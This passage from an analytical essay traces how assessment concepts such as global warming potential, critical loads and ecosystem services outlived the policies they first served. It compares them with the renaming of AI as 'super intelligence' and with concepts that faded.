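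In Entman's terms, the administration frames AI by selecting its promise and leaving out its danger. Trump first proposed the name to calm fears that AI executives had raised about uncontrolled development, according to Hindustan Times' *'Accuracy in language'*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026) quotes the order's phrase "limitless opportunities". But people who associate superintelligence with losing control may hear the name as a warning.

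Renaming can also make evidence harder to collect. The US Census Bureau regularly asks businesses whether they use AI, and its questionnaire now uses the term "Super Intelligence", with a note that this was formerly called artificial intelligence.

| Answer | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

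The share of "do not know" answers rose by 4.3 percentage points, while the share of "no" answers fell by nearly as much. This may be because some firms know they don't use AI but are unsure what super intelligence is. The published data neither show when the new wording began nor rule out other causes. If the new wording caused the change, economists tracking the spread of AI, and the assessments that rely on them, now have a break in one of their main data sources.

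A statute could do more to establish the new term than an order could. Trump's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to send him proposed wording for a legal definition. That day, Trump complained online about a Fox News presenter who kept saying "artificial", and he claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make his term mandatory. However, only Congress can change the existing definition, and Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027.

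Some legislators also need the old meaning. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that in September Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which they treated as one type of AI. As the executive order uses the term, a ban on super intelligence would cover everything from weapons software to spam filters. If Congress took up both proposals, it would have to choose one meaning or find another word.

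"Evidence dilemma" was easier to adopt than "super intelligence", even though an assessment cannot give orders, while President Trump could at least change the name on the Pentagon's sign. It was a short name for a problem that most officials had no agreed name for, and they could use it without giving up a word they already used. "General-purpose AI" and "malicious use" also added to the existing vocabulary. If the Safety Report had tried to replace "artificial intelligence" itself, it would have been far less likely to succeed than Trump.

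## Concepts from environmental assessments that outlived the decisions they served

The Safety Report first appeared in 2024, so nobody can yet know whether its terms will outlast today's AI policies, but environmental assessments have a longer record. The IPCC's first climate report, in 1990, contained a measure called global warming potential. Governments used it to set the Kyoto Protocol's targets and still use it, although those targets have lapsed. The concepts of critical loads, from European work on acid rain, and ecosystem services, from a 2005 global assessment, have also outlasted the targets they first served.

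These three concepts are a biased sample because all of them are still in use, so they can't show how often concepts last. A fair comparison also needs concepts that people dropped or never took up.

### How global warming potential works

A country can slow warming by burning less coal, which releases carbon dioxide, or by keeping fewer cattle, which release methane. To count both towards one target, it needs an exchange rate between the gases. Shine, Derwent and colleagues, in *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, a chapter of the 1990 report, defined global warming potential (GWP) as the warming effect of one kilogram of a gas over a chosen number of years, divided by the effect of one kilogram of carbon dioxide over the same years:

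GWP(H) = ∫₀ᴴ a·c(t) dt ÷ ∫₀ᴴ a′·c′(t) dt

Here H is the number of years, a is the heat that a unit of the gas traps, and c(t) is the amount still in the air after t years. The symbols a′ and c′ are the same quantities for carbon dioxide.

Methane traps much more heat than carbon dioxide while it lasts, but most of it breaks down within a few decades. Sarofim and Giordano (2018), in *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates*, calculated that a century after a release, methane's heating effect has fallen to 0.04% of its initial strength, compared with 22% for carbon dioxide. A longer time horizon (H) therefore adds very little to methane's total in the top of the fraction, but much more to carbon dioxide's in the bottom. Shine and colleagues gave methane a GWP of 63 over 20 years, 21 over 100 years and 9 over 500 years.

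A herd of a hundred dairy cows might release roughly 10 tonnes of methane a year. Under the IPCC's 1990 global warming potentials, that is equivalent to 630 tonnes of carbon dioxide over 20 years, 210 tonnes over 100 years or 90 tonnes over 500 years.

The IPCC's *Climate Change 1994* credits the 1990 report with introducing global warming potential, but other researchers had published similar ideas. Lashof and Ahuja (1990) proposed an index of this kind in *Nature*, and Skodvin (1999), in *Making climate change negotiable*, traces the idea to a 1988 paper. In the 1990 report, Shine and colleagues followed the example of ozone depletion potential, which negotiators already used in the Montreal Protocol. The IPCC contributed by presenting the index to climate negotiators with a table of values.

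Shine and colleagues called the values in that table preliminary and wrote that the three time periods "should not be considered as having any special significance".

### From Kyoto to Paris

Governments adopted the measure almost at once. Skodvin argues that they did so because carbon dioxide comes from the core of any industrial economy, which would have made a treaty on that gas alone very hard to accept, especially for the United States. A treaty on "greenhouse gases" let each country look for its cheapest cuts, as long as there was a common way to add the gases together.

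In the *Kyoto Protocol*, adopted in 1997 under the UN's climate convention (UNFCCC), industrialised countries promised to bring their combined emissions at least 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. They used 100-year global warming potentials (GWPs) to add the different gases into one total. Sarofim and Giordano suggest that 100 years may have been chosen partly because it was the middle of the IPCC's three periods of 20, 100 and 500 years.

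The IPCC has revised methane's value several times. The later figures here come from a table by Offset Guide (2019).

| IPCC report | 20 years | 100 years | 500 years | Where governments used the 100-year value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 63 | 21 | 9 | Not in Kyoto's targets |
| 1996 | 56 | 21 | 6.5 | Kyoto's targets for 2008–2012 |
| 2001 | 62 | 23 | 7 | Not in Kyoto's targets |
| 2007 | 72 | 25 | 7.6 | Kyoto's targets for 2013–2020 |
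| 2013 | 84 | 28 | None given | Paris Agreement reporting |

The table omits a temporary change in methane's value. In 1992 the IPCC published only methane's direct effect, without the effects of the other greenhouse gases that methane helps to form. A United Nations document for the negotiators therefore gave the 100-year value as 11, about half the earlier figure, but kept the same concept and 100-year period.

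Kyoto also gave companies a financial interest in the values. Through its offset scheme, a factory in a developing country could earn credits by destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making refrigerants. Under the 1996 values, each tonne destroyed counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

The second and last round of Kyoto targets ended in 2020. The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets no common percentage for industrialised countries and lets each government choose its own target. But the Paris reporting rules, which the UNFCCC published in 2019, require every government to add up its emissions using the 100-year global warming potentials (GWPs) from the IPCC's 2013 report, or from a later report if governments agree on one. Governments may use other measures only for supplementary information.

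Governments adopted a text, drafted by negotiators in November 2022 (UNFCCC, 2022), that extended the same values to reporting under the parent convention by the end of 2024. They will consider by 2028 whether to update the values. According to C2ES's *Assessing the Mandate for MPG Review* (2026), the first official review of the Paris reporting rules has the same deadline.

### Why criticism did not remove it

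Scientists objected to global warming potentials (GWPs) before Kyoto. In a 1996 draft that Skodvin quotes, the climate scientists Steven Smith and Tom Wigley concluded that GWPs "should not be used for policy analysis".

Critics of global warming potential, the measure used to calculate carbon dioxide equivalents, mainly objected that it adds up trapped heat and does not give the resulting temperature. Skodvin and colleagues at CICERO, a climate research centre in Oslo, modelled two cuts that were identical under Kyoto's accounting, each about 10% in carbon dioxide equivalents from 1990 levels. One cut was in carbon dioxide and the other in short-lived gases such as methane. Cutting the short-lived gases slowed warming sooner but left the world warmer in the long run.

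The other objection is to the 100-year period. Sarofim and Giordano quote the IPCC's 2013 statement that there is "no scientific argument" for preferring 100 years to other periods. Keith Shine, who led the 1990 chapter, made much the same point in slides for a UN meeting in Bonn (Shine (2014)). A later preprint, *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change*, calls the measure "unphysical, unintuitive, arbitrary" and recommends removing it from climate policy altogether.

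The choice of period can change which policy looks better. Suppose a country emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 2 million tonnes of methane a year. It can either cut its carbon dioxide by 30% or halve its methane. With the 2013 values, the results are:

| | Total before the cut | Cut carbon dioxide by 30% | Halve methane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year GWP (28) | 156 million tonnes | 19% lower | 18% lower |
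| 20-year GWP (84) | 268 million tonnes | 11% lower | 31% lower |

Neither policy would meet a minister's 25% target on the 100-year measure, but halving methane could meet it on the 20-year measure. The choice of measure matters as much for some real countries. Skodvin reports that New Zealand's total emissions, many of them methane, are 70% lower when measured over 500 years instead of 20.

Global warming potential has several rivals. Global temperature potential, for example, compares the warming at the end of a period, and GWP* accounts for whether methane emissions are rising or falling. Negotiators began discussing common metrics in 2009 and were still discussing them when the UNFCCC (2023) reported on a workshop about the options. EDF's *Paper Proposes Two-Value Reporting Standard for Global Warming Potential* describes the mildest reform, which is to keep the measure and report its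 20-year and 100-year values side by side.

Skodvin thinks the critics of global warming potentials lacked an alternative that was simple enough to negotiate with. A policymaker can multiply tonnes of a gas by a number from a table without a scientist's help. Shackley and Wynne (1997), in *Global Warming Potentials*, add that the measure survived largely because its precise meaning was ambiguous. A scientist can read it as an index of trapped heat and a negotiator as an index of climate change, much as the collectors and biologists at the Berkeley museum used the same outline map for different purposes.

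It may also be good enough. Sarofim and Giordano describe a study in which using 20-year or 100-year values changed the cost of meeting a climate target by less than 4%, although 500-year values raised it by 18%. One reason is that most methane cuts are either cheap, such as capturing gas from landfills, or expensive, such as changing how cattle digest their food, so a different exchange rate alters few decisions. But the study stopped in 2100, which makes measures that emphasise the distant future look worse than they are.

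Sarofim and Giordano also calculated how heavily each period discounts future damage. The 100-year measure matches a discount rate of 3.3% a year, within the range that economists often use for climate policy, while the 20-year measure implies 12.6%. The negotiators had not made this calculation when they chose the 100-year measure, but their choice was defensible.

I think governments kept the 100-year GWP mainly because Kyoto's accounting rules contained only that value, and later negotiators started from those rules. The reasons above don't fully explain the choice, since the 20-year GWP comes from the same formula, appears in the same IPCC tables and is just as simple and ambiguous. As the middle period, 100 years may also have been the easiest compromise, but that seems less important to me.

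Switching would take little arithmetic, since the Paris rules already require governments to report each gas by weight, but it would be politically difficult because countries have made promises in the old units. As in the invented example, a new exchange rate could turn a missed target into a met one, or the reverse.

### Critical loads and the end of equal cuts

In 1985, European countries and Canada agreed to cut sulphur pollution, a cause of acid rain, by 30% from 1980 levels by 1993. The agreement was a protocol to the 1979 Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution. The same percentage for every country looked fair and was easy to check, but it had little to do with where the sulphur fell or what it damaged.

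Scientists working under the convention developed an alternative. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition at which long-term harm to an ecosystem is unlikely. The amount by which pollution goes above it is the exceedance:

Exceedance = deposition − critical load

Two hypothetical places each receive 10 kilograms of sulphur per hectare a year. One is a lake district on granite, which neutralises little acid, so its critical load, the most it can receive without damage, is 3 kilograms. The other is a limestone valley with a critical load of 20. A 30% cut brings both down to 7 kilograms, which is still more than twice the lakes' critical load, while the valley was already well below its own. It would do more good to concentrate the cuts on the power stations upwind of the lakes.

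To apply this to Europe, researchers needed maps of critical loads and models of where each country's pollution came down. *The use of critical loads in emission reduction agreements in Europe* describes the maps behind the second sulphur protocol, which governments signed in Oslo in 1994. Sensitive areas were mostly in northern and central Europe, and the paper describes the amount by which deposition exceeded critical loads as a starting point for the talks.

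The negotiators aimed to remove about 60% of the excess and used models to find a cheap way to do it. The resulting obligations were very unequal. Germany had to cut its sulphur emissions by 83% from 1980 levels by 2000, while Portugal's ceiling for that year was above its 1980 emissions.

Researchers then extended the concept to other pollutants. PBL's *UNECE Crit* explains that the first critical loads were for acidity, and that researchers derived a separate sulphur limit from them for the Oslo talks. The Gothenburg Protocol of 1999 also covered nitrogen, which can acidify soil and over-fertilise it, so researchers had to define new critical loads. A heath, for instance, may lose its heather to grass at a level of nitrogen that would not harm a fertilised field.

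The Gothenburg Protocol set national emission ceilings for 2010. When governments revised it in 2012, they replaced these with percentage cuts for 2020 that differed by country. The concept of critical loads has therefore outlasted two sulphur deadlines and a change in the form of the targets. Umweltbundesamt (2016), Germany's environment agency, also describes the use of critical loads for the European Union's own emission ceilings.

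The official definition of a critical load helped the concept last. A 1988 workshop defined it by the absence of significant harm "according to present knowledge", so new research could change every number on a map without making the concept wrong. A permanent network also had reason to keep using the concept. National centres supply data to a Coordination Centre for Effects, which combines them into European maps. Colleagues regularly ask the convention's officials for new figures, so the officials don't have to remember an old report to keep the concept in use.

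Researchers still use critical loads to measure progress. Forsius and colleagues (2021) used them to study the effects of nitrogen and sulphur on ecosystems. The Finnish Environment Institute (SYKE) reports from this work that exceedances have fallen since 1990, although acidification and over-fertilisation will affect nature for decades.

It is much easier to show that critical loads changed how governments divided the work of cutting sulphur emissions than to show how much the concept reduced those emissions. European sulphur dioxide emissions have fallen by 80% or more since their peak, but countries also replaced coal with gas, and heavy industry collapsed in much of eastern Europe after 1989.

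### "Ecosystem services" gets a rival

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, which more than 1,300 experts completed in 2005, defined ecosystem services as the benefits people obtain from ecosystems. A wetland, for example, may provide fish, hold back floods, filter drinking water and attract birdwatchers. A town that drains the wetland to build houses may have to pay for a water treatment plant and a flood wall.

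The biologists Paul and Anne Ehrlich used the term "ecosystem services" in 1981, more than twenty years before the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment published its main reports in 2005. In 1997 the economist Robert Costanza and colleagues estimated the yearly value of the world's ecosystem services at about $33 trillion. The Assessment took the idea from research and made it familiar to governments, as the IPCC had done with global warming potential.

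In 2010, governments agreed on 20 biodiversity targets for 2020, known as the Aichi targets. One was to restore and safeguard ecosystems that provide essential services. In 2012, governments set up a permanent assessment body with "ecosystem services" in its name, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES). The world fully met none of the 20 Aichi targets, according to a UN review in 2020.

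In 2017, IPBES began using "nature's contributions to people" instead of "ecosystem services". Some governments, notably Bolivia's, had objected from the start that the word "services" implied nature was something to price and sell. The ecologist Sandra Díaz and colleagues defended the change in *Science* in 2018, arguing that natural scientists and economists had dominated research on ecosystem services and that the new approach gave culture and indigenous knowledge a central place. The new term also covers harmful contributions, such as disease-carrying mosquitoes.

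The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, for example, would have listed a sacred forest's spiritual value as a cultural service. People who regard the trees as ancestors may reject that description because they don't think their ancestors provide a service. Under the new approach, an assessment can describe the relationship in their own terms.

Defenders of the older term were annoyed. Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, published five reasons why his journal would not have accepted the *Science* article. He and other critics replied that their field had included culture and social science for years, and that a second term for nearly the same thing would confuse policymakers. They were right that the Assessment had never dealt only with prices. But Díaz and colleagues had the better case that a broadly defined term can still put off people whose cooperation an assessment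 needs.

The global biodiversity framework that governments adopted in Montreal in December 2022 uses both terms. It refers to "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services", wording that makes the old term part of the new one.

The term "ecosystem services" is more secure in statistics. In 2021 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a standard for ecosystem accounts, in which countries record services alongside the extent and condition of their ecosystems. A 2024 EU law requires member states to report such accounts. Statisticians can count tonnes of timber and stored carbon or visits to a park, but a community's relationship with its ancestors would be much harder to record in this way.

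A standing body does not necessarily preserve a concept. IPBES has "ecosystem services" in its name, but it also gave its members a forum in which to object to the term. The accounts gave people less opportunity to contest the term and a more practical reason to keep it.

### What makes an assessment influential

The most thorough research on this subject came from a Harvard project, which Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson summarised in their 2006 book *Global Environmental Assessments*. The book compares assessments of climate change, acid rain and chemical pollution with more local work, including climate forecasts in Zimbabwe and studies of sea-level rise in Maine and Hawai'i.

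*Information as Influence*, an earlier paper from the same project by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, identified three judgements that decide whether people respond to an assessment. People judge whether it is salient, meaning relevant to a choice they face; whether it is credible as science; and whether it is legitimate, which depends on whether the process was fair and took account of their interests.

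Different audiences can judge the same report differently, and improving one quality may damage another. If an assessment team invites every government to edit its draft, officials' involvement may make the report more legitimate to them but less credible to scientists.

The 2006 book also found that assessments were especially likely to affect behaviour when scientists, policymakers and other interested people kept working together. Critical loads fit this finding well. For years, the people who drew the maps met with the people who negotiated the treaties, and as late as 2017 IVL, a Swedish research institute, brought together about 70 experts, scientists and policymakers to discuss 50 years of work on air pollution. Legitimacy also helps explain why IPBES changed its terms, since Bolivia's objection was about whose view of nature counted.

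Global warming potential is harder for the theory to explain. Its official role grew even as it lost credibility among specialists, including the scientist who had led the original chapter, who voiced doubts about it. The three judgements may better explain why people adopt a concept than why they keep using it. An official who reports emissions under the Paris Agreement has to use the 100-year values whether or not they seem credible.

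This also complicates the contrast between conceptual and instrumental influence, which goes back to Weiss's work on how officials use research. Global warming potential changed how governments thought about climate change by leading them to treat different gases as interchangeable. But that way of thinking lasted partly because particular decisions had made it compulsory. Kyoto's targets expired, but its units carried over into the next agreement.

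### Concepts that faded

The 1990 IPCC chapter by Shine and colleagues provides a small sample that includes both concepts that lasted and concepts that didn't. It described four ways to compare greenhouse gases. One compared equal numbers of molecules in the atmosphere, and another compared equal weights. A third measured how much actual changes in each gas had contributed to warming, and the fourth was global warming potential. Scientists still use the third, but only global warming potential became the basis of climate accounting.

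The practical reason was that the first three start from the amount of gas in the air, whereas a treaty limits what countries emit. Shine and colleagues recognised that a measure for emissions might be far more useful for policy. The IPCC (2007) later explained that a strategy covering several gases needs numerical values for trading one against another.

Even within the table of GWPs, many of the values had little effect on treaties. The chapter gave nitrogen oxides, which come from engines and power stations, a 100-year value of 40, and estimated that they caused 6% of the total warming effect of 1990 emissions, compared with 4% for nitrous oxide. But nitrogen oxides warm the climate only indirectly, through chemical reactions that were hard to model, and Kyoto's list of gases left them out. The IPCC dropped the 500-year values from its main table in 2013 and restored them in 2021, but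 they never became the basis of any climate target.

Another concept that failed to last was a limit on the speed of warming. In 1990, experts from the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases, a small precursor to the IPCC, proposed limiting total warming to 1 or 2°C and its speed to 0.1°C per decade. Two degrees became central to climate policy and is in the Paris Agreement, but the speed limit is not, although speed matters to forests that have to move north as their climate changes. The group soon gave way to the IPCC. The world has since warmed at roughly twice the proposed speed, and few governments would want to adopt a limit they were already breaking.

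The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment divided ecosystem services into provisioning, regulating, cultural and supporting services. Supporting services, such as soil formation, make the others possible. Accountants and economists saw a risk of counting the same benefit twice, since the value of a wheat harvest already includes the soil's contribution. Most later classifications dropped or replaced the supporting category.

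| Concept | Place in a treaty or official accounts | Calculation that needs it | Standing body that uses it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100-year GWP | Kyoto targets, Paris reporting | Adding up different gases | IPCC | Still compulsory |
| Critical loads | Oslo and Gothenburg protocols | Maps of excess pollution | Coordination Centre for Effects | Still in use |
| Ecosystem services | Biodiversity targets, UN and EU accounts | Ecosystem accounts | IPBES, in part | Shares its place with a rival |
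| GWP of nitrogen oxides | None in Kyoto | None in Kyoto's accounts | IPCC, occasionally | Little use in policy |
| Limit on the speed of warming | None | None | None after the group ended | Largely forgotten |
| Supporting services | None | Gets in the way of accounts | None | Mostly dropped |

The clearest difference between the top and bottom halves of the table is whether an official calculation needed the concept. Having a standing body seems to matter less, since not everything the IPCC published became policy and IPBES replaced part of its own vocabulary.

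But six cases cannot settle the matter, especially when they were chosen with their outcomes known. The direction of causation is also uncertain. Negotiators may have put global warming potential into the Kyoto Protocol because it was already the most useful measure, in which case its usefulness would explain both why it entered the treaty and why it stayed in use.

Whole assessments can fade too, and these are the easiest to overlook. In 1995 the UN Environment Programme published the *Global Biodiversity Assessment*, a volume of more than 1,100 pages. The governments that belonged to the UN's biodiversity convention had not asked for it and made little use of it. A historian who works backwards from today's treaties would probably miss it.

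A better test would start with every term in an assessment when it is published. A researcher could take the glossary of the Safety Report's 2026 edition, record which terms already appeared in a law or an official calculation, and check every term again in 2046, including the forgotten ones.
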